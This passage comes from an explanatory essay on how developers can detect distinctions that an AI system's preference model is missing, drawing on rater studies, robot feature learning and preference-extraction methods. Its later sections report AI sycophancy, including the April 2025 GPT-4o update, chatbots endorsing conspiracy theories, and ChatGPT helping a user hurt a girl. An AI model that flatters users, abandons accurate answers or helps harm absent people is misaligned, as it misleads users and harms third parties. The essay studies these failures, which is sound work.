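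On average, people changed their answer to the same scenario 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when several features favoured each patient. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). An earlier, smaller study of kidney choices, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), also found that models trained on different sessions made different predictions.

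The timing of inconsistent answers can help distinguish a change of mind from noise. Careless slips should be about as common within a session as between sessions, while a change of mind should mostly show up between them. Suppose the user sends the accurate draft in all ten situations in one session and the discreet draft in all ten in a later session. The choices look random when pooled, even though they are perfectly consistent within each session.

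Even so, the date doesn't prove that the user's values changed. The first ten situations may have involved public news and the next ten secrets, in which case the assistant is missing a distinction. An investigator can check by asking the user to choose again in one of the early situations. If the user still picks the accurate draft, the situations differ. Collecting both judgments of a disclosure on the same day also rules out most changes of mind.

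About a third of Keswani and colleagues' participants (153) were relatively unstable both in their answers to repeated scenarios and in the models that fitted them. Models trained on these participants' choices had error rates about 16 percentage points higher than models trained on the choices of people who were stable on both measures. In three of four comparisons, the unstable participants' models also made more errors as time passed after training. A system could easily mistake this decline in accuracy for a missing feature.

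Some people relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the first kind of change but not the second, and that choices alone don't show which has occurred.

### Contrast pairs

An investigator who suspects that a particular distinction is missing can test for it directly with contrast pairs, which are pairs of cases that are as similar as possible except for the suspected difference. For example, the assistant tells the cousin in both cases that the aunt is going into hospital, but in one case the aunt had announced it over lunch, and in the other she had told only the user, in confidence. The assistant gives both disclosures the same score.

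Suppose 20 people who care about confidences each judge one such pair of disclosures. About 17 will object only to the one that breaks the confidence, and probably nobody will object only to the other. If the difference didn't matter to people, anyone who objected to just one disclosure would be equally likely to object to either. The chance that all 17 would object to the one that breaks the confidence would then be 1 in 131,072.

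Contrast pairs can also separate features that usually occur together. If messages that break a confidence tend to be long, the investigator can write long and short versions of both a message that reveals a secret and one that shares public news. If people object to both versions of the secret and neither version of the public news, length isn't the reason they object.

Changing only one thing between two prompts is difficult, because people also react to differences that the investigator considers irrelevant. In three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be equivalent, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the request. A study that uses contrast pairs therefore needs equivalent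 pairs as a control, to measure how much people's answers vary without any important difference between the prompts.

The investigator may also be missing a distinction when judging two prompts equivalent. One of the reactor prompts asked how to increase the reaction rapidly, and the other asked how to maximise power output. A single person's extreme ratings are probably an accident. But if most people had rated the second prompt much lower, they might have seen a difference between sabotage and reckless operation that the researchers had overlooked.

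People were better at recognising differences that the researchers did consider important. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other. People rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in only 7.9% of 392 comparisons.

### Asking people for their reasons

The simplest way to find out why the aunt objected is to ask her. She will probably say that she had told the user in confidence, and this may be all the evidence an investigator needs. But people can be wrong about their reasons, especially when they had no strong preference.

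*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Instead, they described nonexistent differences between the pairs.

Wu tested whether people who compare chatbot replies would make similar mistakes. Fifty participants chose the better of two replies and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had preferred a reply that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The reply swapped in called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

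These results don't mean that all stated reasons are invented. Some participants who hadn't reported the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The participants were also comparing unfamiliar texts in which they had no personal stake, while the aunt is talking about her own secret.

People did much better in the experiments by Morris and colleagues. After making 100 choices, participants reported how much weight they had given to each of nine attributes. Their reports correlated with the weights researchers calculated from their choices, with averages of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of only 0.44. Other people who saw all of someone's choices and received a bonus for accuracy were worse at estimating that person's weights, so participants apparently knew something that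 the choices alone didn't reveal.

About half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report. The averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without these participants. People were less accurate at reporting how they combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% identified their method completely correctly, although guessing would have given about 17%.

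Morris and colleagues gave participants a list of attributes and told them beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, so their results support asking people how much a suspected distinction matters to them. The results don't show that people can name a distinction nobody has listed. Short lists of reasons have the same limitation. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, the options were "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" and "other". An annotator who cared about a broken confidence could choose "less harmful" or "other", and the researchers would learn little from either choice. The link between annotators' reasons and how often they agreed was also not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

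A stated reason is more useful if an investigator tests it with contrast pairs. If the aunt says she minds because she had asked for secrecy, she should react differently to two disclosures that differ only in whether she had asked for it.

### Prejudiced reactions

A system perhaps shouldn't adopt every distinction that is real, stable and widely shared. Suppose one disclosure in ten goes to the cousin's foreign-born husband, and each relative objects to 90% of these and 5% of the others. Two relatives will both object to 8.3% of disclosures, and the ICC will again be 0.56. The repeated-judgments test gives the same result for a prejudice as for a concern about confidentiality, because it measures only whether people react to the same cases.

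A relative may object that the husband gossips, which could be the real reason or an excuse. Contrast pairs can help show which. If people object less to a husband who gossips just as much but was born nearby, gossip doesn't fully explain their objections.

The kidney study shows how a feature can be relevant for one reason and questionable for another. Some people may rank a patient who used to drink heavily lower because they expect the transplant to be less successful. But Keswani and colleagues listed the expected years of life gained and the chance of rejection separately. If people who believe those figures still favour the patient who drank less, they may be judging which patient is more deserving. A better statistical model of people's choices can't tell us whether a hospital should do the same, because that is a moral question.

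One possible safeguard is to show people the pattern in their own answers and ask whether they want the system to follow it. Someone who hadn't noticed they treated the husband differently might decide the system shouldn't do the same. But people can defend a prejudice even after thinking about it, so the opinions of those it affects matter too.

A system can also use a distinction to predict reactions without using it to judge outcomes. For example, the assistant could warn the user that an uncle will be angry if the husband hears the news, without treating the husband's birthplace as a reason to keep it from him. Keeping prediction and judgment separate is harder if the assistant scores outcomes by how many people they upset. The uncle's anger then lowers the score for telling the husband, and the assistant acts on the uncle's prejudice even though its evaluation has no feature for birthplace.

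## From the signal to the distinction that is missing

Contrast pairs can test a suspected distinction, but an investigator first has to suspect one. Extra agreement between raters suggests the assistant is missing a distinction, but doesn't show which one. To find it, the investigator can ask people to teach the missing feature by example, or search their past choices for candidates. If a candidate removes the misfit on new cases, that also confirms the signal was sound, because a feature defined in advance can't predict random errors.

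### Teaching a feature by example

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, describe a robot that asks a person for feature traces when its features don't explain her push. To give a trace, she moves the robot's arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. If the robot was carrying a cup over her laptop, she starts with its hand above the laptop and pulls it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. She doesn't have to name the feature or demonstrate the whole task.

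A small neural network learns the feature's value φ(s), between 0 and 1, at each position s. Within a trace, each position should have a higher value than the ones after it. The network gives this ordering the probability

P(s over s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)),

which is the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, applied to one feature instead of a whole evaluation. Training minimises

L = −Σ log P(s over s′) − ½ Σ [log P(a over b) + log P(b over a)].

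The first sum covers every ordered pair of positions within a trace. The second covers pairs of starting points and pairs of end points from different traces, and it rewards the network for giving both members of a pair the same value. Without the second sum, one trace might run from 0.9 down to 0.6 and another from 0.5 down to 0.1, even though both started right above the laptop.

A few traces produce many comparisons. The average trace in one set of experiments had 39 positions, which give 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 ties. However, neighbouring positions are so alike that many of these comparisons add little information.

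An expert taught a seven-jointed arm six features, using 40 traces for each of the two harder ones and 20 for each of the others. The researchers trained the network on subsets of these traces. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely matched the true ones across 10,000 test positions, many of them far from any trace. The network learned only the general shape of the most complex feature, which penalised hitting two objects or passing between them.

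Accidental correlations also caused problems for the network. Its possible inputs were the positions of the robot's joints and of nearby objects, and the orientation of the robot's hand. Training on all of these together worked poorly, so the researchers used either positions or orientations. To choose between them, someone had to know roughly what kind of feature was missing.

Bobu and colleagues compared their method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network infers the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks, the true reward depended equally on a feature the robot had and one it lacked. Deep inverse reinforcement learning also received the known features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 positions, more than the traces had. The reward learned from traces was still closer to the true one at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). It also improved with more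 data, while the reward learned from demonstrations showed no such trend. A likely reason is that a demonstration reflects all of a person's preferences at once and mostly avoids bad positions, while a trace isolates one preference and begins in a bad position, such as directly over the laptop.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were far closer to the expert's than to random ones. The remaining difference from the expert was not significant (p = 0.096), which with 12 people doesn't show that they taught equally well. Rewards built on their features still beat the rival method, even though it had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. (An expert also supplied the corrections that set the weights on the taught features.)

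The researchers had told participants which feature to teach. In a home, the person would have to work that out, although someone who has just pushed a robot's arm away probably knows why. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the person might not know how to teach a feature as abstract as comfort.

Once the robot has learned the feature, it uses the push it couldn't explain to set the feature's weight. That push is a poor test of the feature, because the robot asked for the traces to explain it, so the next push is a better test. After that push, the robot estimates its situational confidence again with the longer list of features, and another low estimate suggests that the new feature is wrong or that something else is missing.

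Something similar could work for the assistant. The user could write several versions of how the aunt shared her news and put them in order: she made the user promise not to tell, she mentioned it in private, she told the user in front of two cousins, she announced it over lunch. But the assistant can learn from this only if its input includes how the user heard the news, because the message to the cousin is the same in every version.

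### Asking about a neglected feature

A robot can ask a more precise question when the feature is already on its list and only the weight is uncertain. Merker and colleagues give every feature its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …).

Here βᵢ measures how much attention the person paid to feature i while demonstrating. If βᵢ is near zero, the path is equally probable whatever the weight θᵢ. The robot then can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping the cup upright.

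To decide which features vary enough to count as neglected, the robot compares their variation with what simulated people produce when they do or don't attend to those features, and picks the set that best explains the pattern. It also uses a language model to estimate which features matter for the task. The robot then fills in a template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it assumes a high β for the features it named and a low β for the rest. It assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

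In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to five targeted ones. Its advantage over robots that asked about random features varied. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because paths that were good in other respects often stayed low. The method also handled four irrelevant features, such as distance from a fork, because GPT-5.2 first removed them from the list.

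Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real Franka arm under three conditions: the robot gave no context, showed its current estimate of the best path, or named the feature it was uncertain about.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no context | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
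| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Reward is scaled so that 1 is the full range of the test paths, so the gain was small, though the result was significantly better than in the other conditions (p < 0.001). Workload and preference did not differ significantly. Much of the gain came from the learner's assumption about attention. Without that assumption, the demonstrations that followed a named feature also made the reward worse (−0.017). With the assumption applied in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The named feature was always the right one, so the study tested the effect of asking the question, not the robot's ability to detect what to ask.

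A robot that lacks a laptop feature can't fill in the template. It can only show its path and ask what is wrong. People who saw only the path often misidentified the neglected feature, even though they had been reminded of all four goals. A better time to ask is just after a push or a complaint, when the person has a particular fault in mind.

People can also describe what they like in their own words. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* combines such descriptions with choices and feature-by-feature comparisons. In its example, if someone picking mushrooms explains her choice by colour and shape, the learner can infer that weight may not matter to her. To find a missing feature, an investigator would instead look for a reason that matches no feature on the learner's list.

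### Extracting candidates from people's choices

OpenAI's search of ChatGPT conversations grouped its diagnoses by theme. Other methods look for themes in people's choices between two replies, and developers already have large collections of these choices.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI, 2024) gives a language model pairs of replies, along with the reply people chose from each pair, and the model proposes principles that would explain the choices. The algorithm clusters similar principles, keeps one from each cluster, tests them against the comparisons and returns those that perform best. It measures success by how often a language model that follows the principles makes the same choices as people.

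*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* tested ICAI on three collections with six sets of models. It also tested a refinement, ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and has a model rewrite mediocre ones based on where they succeeded and failed. The table shows how often each method matched people's choices; guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Comparisons used to find principles | New comparisons |
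|---|---|---|
| ICAI, a language model reads the list and decides | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| ICAI, majority vote of the principles | 69.5% | 60.7% |
| ICAI+, a language model reads the list and decides | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| ICAI+, majority vote of the principles | 70.2% | 64.6% |

Majority voting with the original principles scored almost nine points lower on new comparisons, so part of the apparent success was overfitting. The language model's results held up better, but they are weaker evidence about the list because, as the paper points out, a model that reads the principles can apply criteria that are missing from them. For example, a model might choose correctly with a list that doesn't mention confidences because it has already learned that people mind having them broken.

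The wording of a principle doesn't determine what it means, either. When two different models both thought a principle applied, they agreed on which reply it favoured about 73% of the time, while the same model asked twice gave the same answer about 81% of the time. An investigator who adopts a principle therefore needs to keep examples with it.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for patterns before anyone has described them. They convert each reply in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with only a few active features, then expresses the difference using about four of 32 features. GPT-5 reads pairs where a feature is strong and describes how the replies differ. A smaller model checks the description on 300 other pairs.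 A regression then measures whether the feature predicts people's choices, controlling for reply length.

Across seven collections, these features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance, while an ordinary reward model scored 0.766. A few readable features thus captured roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. In one collection, annotators had written down their reasons, and 60.4% of these reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues also compared the ten leading features from their method with the ten from ICAI on each of five collections. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs and 28 of ICAI's were significant predictors.

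A significant predictor can have a misleading name. In one collection, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Most of the annotators had described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment was an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the examples and found that people had been asking about other topics. The annotators apparently disliked irrelevant advice, but a reward model that learned to penalise mentions of sustainability would do so even when someone had asked about it.

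The choice of replies also limits what any of these methods can find. If both drafts to the cousin always reveal the hospital stay, people's choices can't show whether they mind. If only one draft reveals it, the reason to object is how the user heard the news, and the embeddings of the replies don't include that. The method might find that people slightly prefer replies that name the hospital, because most news isn't secret. Including interactions between the prompt and the reply improved predictions on one collection from 0.647 to 0.674, although the average gain over response embeddings alone was below 0.01.

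Another group of methods writes rubrics, lists of criteria for scoring replies. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) replaces a reward model's numerical weights with a rubric that people can read and edit. These methods differ in how strictly they check a criterion. *CDRRM* (2026) keeps a rubric if a language model following it picks the same reply as the person did in the pair that produced the rubric. Because there are only two replies, a rubric unrelated to the person's reasons would pass about half the time. In the example of the discreet draft, a rule favouring short messages would pass as easily as a rule about keeping confidences.

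*PReMISE* (2026) keeps a criterion only if the chosen reply scores higher on it in a large enough share of relevant pairs. This removes criteria, such as length, that distinguish many replies but favor the chosen one only about half the time. The same rule could also remove the distinction an investigator is looking for. When half of the raters care about confidences and half don't, the chosen reply may score higher on keeping them only about half the time, even though this criterion explains much of the raters' disagreement. An investigator should therefore keep such criteria and check whether they predict where people disagree.

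### Distinctions that the proposing model doesn't draw

A language model can propose only distinctions that it can put into words. This is a minor problem for the two-feature assistant, because any current language model can suggest confidentiality. It matters more when the proposing model and the system being studied learned from the same data, or when the distinction has no familiar name.

Sparse autoencoders reduce this dependence but don't remove it. An embedding model must still represent the distinction, and a language model must describe it. In Movva and colleagues' tests, only about 20 of the 32 features had descriptions that passed the check, and the researchers left the others out of their analysis. Some of those were probably noise, but a real distinction that GPT-5 couldn't describe would have been left out too. Replacing the embedding model produced very similar features, so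 the method is stable, but both embedding models could be missing the same distinction.

The description may also be too broad. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports a feature that GPT-4o's descriptions linked to ethical considerations, including privacy, respect and responsible communication. A feature that covers all of these might not separate a secret from other personal news.

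*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) tests an extraction method by generating artificial choices from a known principle and checking whether the algorithm recovers it. But researchers can test only principles they have thought of, so success is little evidence that the method would recover distinctions nobody has named.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much readable criteria leave out. Their 42 tasks were to predict real decisions, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers upvoted. They used four methods to discover criteria and had language models or programs score each text on those criteria. They compared a model that saw only these scores with one trained on the text itself.

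For upvotes on short stories, increasing the criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665. The model that read the text scored 0.79. Some of its advantage came from clues unrelated to quality, but the researchers estimated that it would still score about 0.73 without them.

They also estimated how much undiscovered criteria could add, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals they haven't caught. If the latest round of discovery improved the score by G, and a share μ of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria should add at most about

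G · μ / (1 − μ).

For example, if the round added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, the rest should add no more than 0.001. For the stories, Spangher and colleagues put the ceiling at 0.668, well below 0.73. The estimate assumes that the methods find valuable criteria first, and it covers only criteria that they might eventually propose. A distinction that none of them can express won't appear in any round, so it doesn't affect μ.

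The model trained on the text can reveal such a distinction indirectly if the text contains it. Where this model predicts people's choices better than the criteria do, the list of criteria is probably missing something. Two annotators read 50 texts per task that the model rated highly and the criteria rated low. They noticed clear writing or a twist in many of them, and novelty in others. They could often name a quality but not describe it precisely enough for a language model to detect. In such cases examples may work better than a description, and people can teach the quality by ranking texts, as they did with positions of the robot's arm.

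### Testing "told in confidence"

To find candidates for the distinction the assistant may be missing, the investigator takes disclosures that both raters objected to and pairs each with one that scores the same on truth and usefulness but drew no objection. She gives the pairs to a language model, along with a record of how the user learned each piece of news, and asks some of the raters for their reasons. Suppose this produces three candidates: "mentions health", "comes from the aunt" and "told in confidence".

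She defines the last as news that the source asked or clearly expected the user not to pass on. Someone who hasn't seen any objections then labels a thousand new disclosures. The assistant uses the old disclosures to estimate the objection rate with and without each feature, and predicts how many of the new ones will draw objections from both raters. For the table, suppose health comes up in 60% of the confidences and 10% of other news.

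| Feature added | Double objections predicted | Average squared error | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.117 | 0.065 |
| Mentions health | 30 | 0.105 | 0.054 |
| Told in confidence, but the labeller misses one in five | 69 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| Told in confidence | 83 | 0.052 | 0 |

Both raters object to about 83 of the new disclosures. "Mentions health" improves the predictions because health news is often secret, but it leaves most of the double objections unexplained. "Told in confidence" predicts the right number. The raters also agree no more often than the assistant predicts, both among disclosures with that label and among those without it, so the original signal was sound. If the prediction had been 69, careless labels or a second missing distinction could have caused the shortfall. The investigator would then have someone else repeat the labelling before looking for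 another feature.

The investigator needs new disclosures because a wrong candidate can fit the old ones. In the old record, 12 of the aunt's 20 pieces of news drew objections, so "comes from the aunt" looked like a good explanation. It fails when she shares public news and other relatives share secrets. But if the new disclosures resemble the old ones, a wrong candidate can pass again. The investigator therefore adds contrast pairs in which the source, subject and length of the message vary independently of whether the news was secret.

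If a candidate fails, she rejects it but keeps the signal as long as the raters still agree more often than the assistant predicts. If that extra agreement has also disappeared from the new disclosures, the signal may have been a coincidence or have come from something that has since changed, such as an unclear instruction to the raters.

After accepting "told in confidence", she has to check that the assistant acts on it. The assistant's rule is to withhold whatever would probably cause an objection, so it should now hold back the 100 confidences in a thousand disclosures and send the other 900. Objections should fall from 135 to about 45. If it predicts the objections correctly but still reveals secrets, it has the feature, and the remaining fault is in how it uses its predictions.

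## How soon the signals arrive, and omissions that produce none

The investigator who identified "told in confidence" had a lot of material. One disclosure in ten broke a confidence, and her raters knew how the user had heard each piece of news. A developer who simply releases a system and waits for people to react has much less to go on, and is relying on five premises:

1. The system will meet a case that turns on the missing distinction.
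2. Somebody will notice that it handled the case badly.
3. That person will react where the system or its developers can observe it.
4. The developers will read the reaction as a sign that something is missing, and won't dismiss it as noise.
5. All this will happen before the omission does serious or irreversible harm.

If all five hold, the symptoms reveal the omission in time. If any one fails, they may not.

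### How long a rare case takes to show up

Milli and colleagues' obedient robot decides after ten orders whether its features are good enough. If one case in a thousand depends on the missing distinction, ten orders have only about a 1% chance of including one. It takes about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A single odd reaction in 3,000 also looks like somebody's mistake, so the system needs enough of them to form a pattern.

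The repeated-judgments test gives an idea of how many. Let f be the share of the assistant's disclosures that break a confidence. Raters object to 90% of those and 5% of the rest, a gap of 0.85. Compared with noise at the same overall rate, the share of disclosures to which two raters both object rises by

f(1 − f) × 0.85².

When f is 0.1, this is 6.5 percentage points. An alarm that goes off at six double objections in 100 disclosures gives a false alarm about 1% of the time and catches the missing distinction about five times in six. The first row of the table uses this alarm, and the alarms in the other rows have roughly the same two rates.

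| Share that break a confidence | Disclosures needed | Double objections from noise | Double objections with the hidden distinction | Confidences broken by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,200 | 4.1 | 12.7 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 57,000 | 147 | 189 | 57 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.2 million | 13,040 | 13,420 | 520 |

The excess shrinks in proportion to f, but accidental double objections stay at about 0.25% of disclosures. Once those accidents dominate, a distinction ten times rarer takes about a hundred times as many cases to detect. An assistant that makes 20 disclosures a day for one family would need almost eight years to reach 57,000. A company that pooled records from many families could collect that many in a day, if the families agreed.

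These figures are optimistic because they assume that the investigator knows the overall objection rate exactly. When f is 0.001, that rate is 5.085%, and an investigator who believed it was 5.75% would expect 189 double objections anyway. The figures also assume that every rater cares about confidences. If only half do, the 57,000 rises to about 860,000.

The assumption that nothing else makes raters agree is the hardest to meet. When f is 0.001, the hidden distinction produces an intraclass correlation of only 0.015. A slight shared dislike of messages that begin with "Unfortunately" could produce one as large. A larger sample doesn't help, because it also makes the irrelevant correlation easier to detect.

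Serious faults can be rare. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers could find these cases because they had defined the harm in advance and used a classifier to look for it. This would be much harder for someone whose only clue was that the model agreed with users slightly too often.

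Forecasting has the same limitation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Their method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, even if it hasn't produced one yet, and extrapolates from the riskiest queries. Suppose this probability, p, is 0.1% for the riskiest of 100 queries and 1% for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, p will be about 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 and about 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

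When Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of misuse in 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, the method needs a yes-or-no test for the behaviour, so somebody must write a test for broken confidences before the method can forecast how often the assistant will break one. It also assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use.

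### Noticing, and reacting where someone can see

Raters paid to judge every disclosure will report most of what bothers them, but people in ordinary life report much less. Suppose half of the relatives whose secrets the assistant reveals find out, half of those complain to the user, and the user mentions half of the complaints to the assistant. The assistant then hears about one broken confidence in eight.

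Silence on this scale slows detection. Suppose two observers each have a 30% chance of visibly objecting to a broken confidence, instead of 90%. The gap between that chance and the background rate of objections falls from 85 percentage points to 25. The test then requires about 2,500 disclosures instead of 100, even though the share that break a confidence is still one in ten.

*Who's in Charge?* found that some users noticed something had gone wrong and others didn't. Users who had sent partners and relatives messages that Claude drafted often came back to say they regretted it, some writing "It wasn't me." Other users had come to believe conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, and had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships as a result. Most of them still held the belief and expressed no regret. The study could count a harm as real only if the user described it in the same conversation,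 so it would have missed anyone who felt regret a week later or kept it private.

Delay matters most when the harm is irreversible. The user whose spreadsheet data vanished gave OpenAI a very clear signal, but only after running the macro. The aunt likewise complains only after the cousin has learned about the hospital, and an apology can't undo that.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

People can also notice a fault, report it and have the report set aside. This happened at OpenAI in spring 2025, with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was too eager to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's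 standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. The hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk for some time. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

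The programmer Willison (2025) considers this OpenAI's biggest mistake, and OpenAI also calls it the wrong decision. The mistake was less obvious at the time. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they feel uneasy about half of them, their unease is weak evidence, and a company that always deferred to it would hold back half of its harmless updates.

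The A/B test results were also less trustworthy because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and the test relied partly on the same ratings. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would probably do well in the test whether or not it was more helpful, so the testers' impressions were a more independent check.

The distinction between pleasing people and helping them seems to have been present in training but given too little weight. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI believes its main reward signal had kept the tendency in check until several changes, including the new reward for ratings, weakened that signal's influence. Going back to the earlier version fixed the problem without adding a new concept.

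The release tests come closer to missing the distinction. A thumbs-up counts the same whether the reply was helpful or flattering, and none of the tests OpenAI ran before a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI as a whole had the concept, but it based its decision on measurements that left it out. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, though their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

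The signal took about three days after the release to have an effect. Conditions were unusually favourable because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, very many people saw it, and they already had a word for it.

### Harm to people outside the conversation

Some omissions produce no signal even when cases are common, because the person harmed may have no contact with the system. For example, an aunt may never learn that the cousin knows.

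In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the model to affirm what users had done and another not to. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the replies 9% higher.

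The friend or relative on the other side of the conflict couldn't rate the responses. The affirming model also mentioned that person less often, which may partly explain why users became less willing to make up. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the chat, so the experiment doesn't show how many apologies people withheld. But if developers had trained a model on users' ratings, they would have rewarded the affirming behavior, which was worse for the absent person.

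Sheahan reports one case that was found only by luck. A user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT helped with increasingly harsh tactics. OpenAI's search for worsening mood flagged the conversation because the user was growing anxious about whether she would reply. The rule ChatGPT broke was meant to protect the girl, whose feelings appeared nowhere in the data. If the plan had worked and pleased the user, the search would have missed the conversation.

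### Users who are content

People may also fail to react because the omission suits them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions to versions with standing instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, flatter mildly, or flatter strongly. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6%, and the strongly flattering version 8.7%.

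About 400 people then used one of the four versions, either to discuss topics such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the default. Their ratings of the default and the flattering versions did not differ significantly. These ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the default to a version that abandoned the right answer more than nine times in ten.

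The participants had little opportunity to catch the model making a mistake, though, because the policy questions had no correct answer. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions either. Naveed and Fain's results are therefore good evidence that approval can fail to reveal a fault, but weaker evidence that people would keep approving of a model after seeing it make mistakes.

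People notice flattery when there is a lot of it. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering, and they recognised the increase. In most situations they found the replies less warm once the flattery became heavy, although in personal conflicts about relationships the most extreme replies seemed warmer again. Gushing praise is thus more likely to draw comment than moderate validation, which may be why the April 2025 update drew a response within days.

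### Evaluators who are too alike

A panel of raters can't report a difference that none of them cares about. If 5% of the population care about a distinction, a random panel of ten people has a 60% chance of including none of them, and it takes 59 people to bring that chance below 5%. Real panels are seldom random. If a company recruits its raters from one country or one profession, a larger panel may just contain more people of the same kind. Similarly, AI models with similar training can agree because they are all missing the same distinction.

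One such person on the panel may not be enough, because a single objection among ten votes looks like a mistake. The college-advice chatbot learned to leave out the Pell Grant even though a few of its raters needed to hear about it.

### A wrong without a name

Sometimes the people affected have no settled concept for what is happening to them. *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (Fricker, 2016) discusses Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University before anyone used the term "sexual harassment". *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) gives the details. Wood's job in a physics laboratory brought her into regular contact with a professor who kept touching her. She developed chronic arm pain that several doctors couldn't relieve. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and resigned in 1974. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked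 why she had left, and she could say only that her reasons were personal. The official refused her claim, and she lost an appeal.

In 1975 Wood asked her former colleague Lin Farley and Farley's feminist discussion group for help. Every member had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for the behaviour so they could advertise it. One of them suggested "sexual harassment".

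According to Fricker, Wood experienced the professor's behaviour as upsetting, intimidating and demeaning, but sensed that none of these words captured it. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. People suffer it when they can't make sense of an important experience or explain it to others, partly because their group has had too little say in forming shared concepts.

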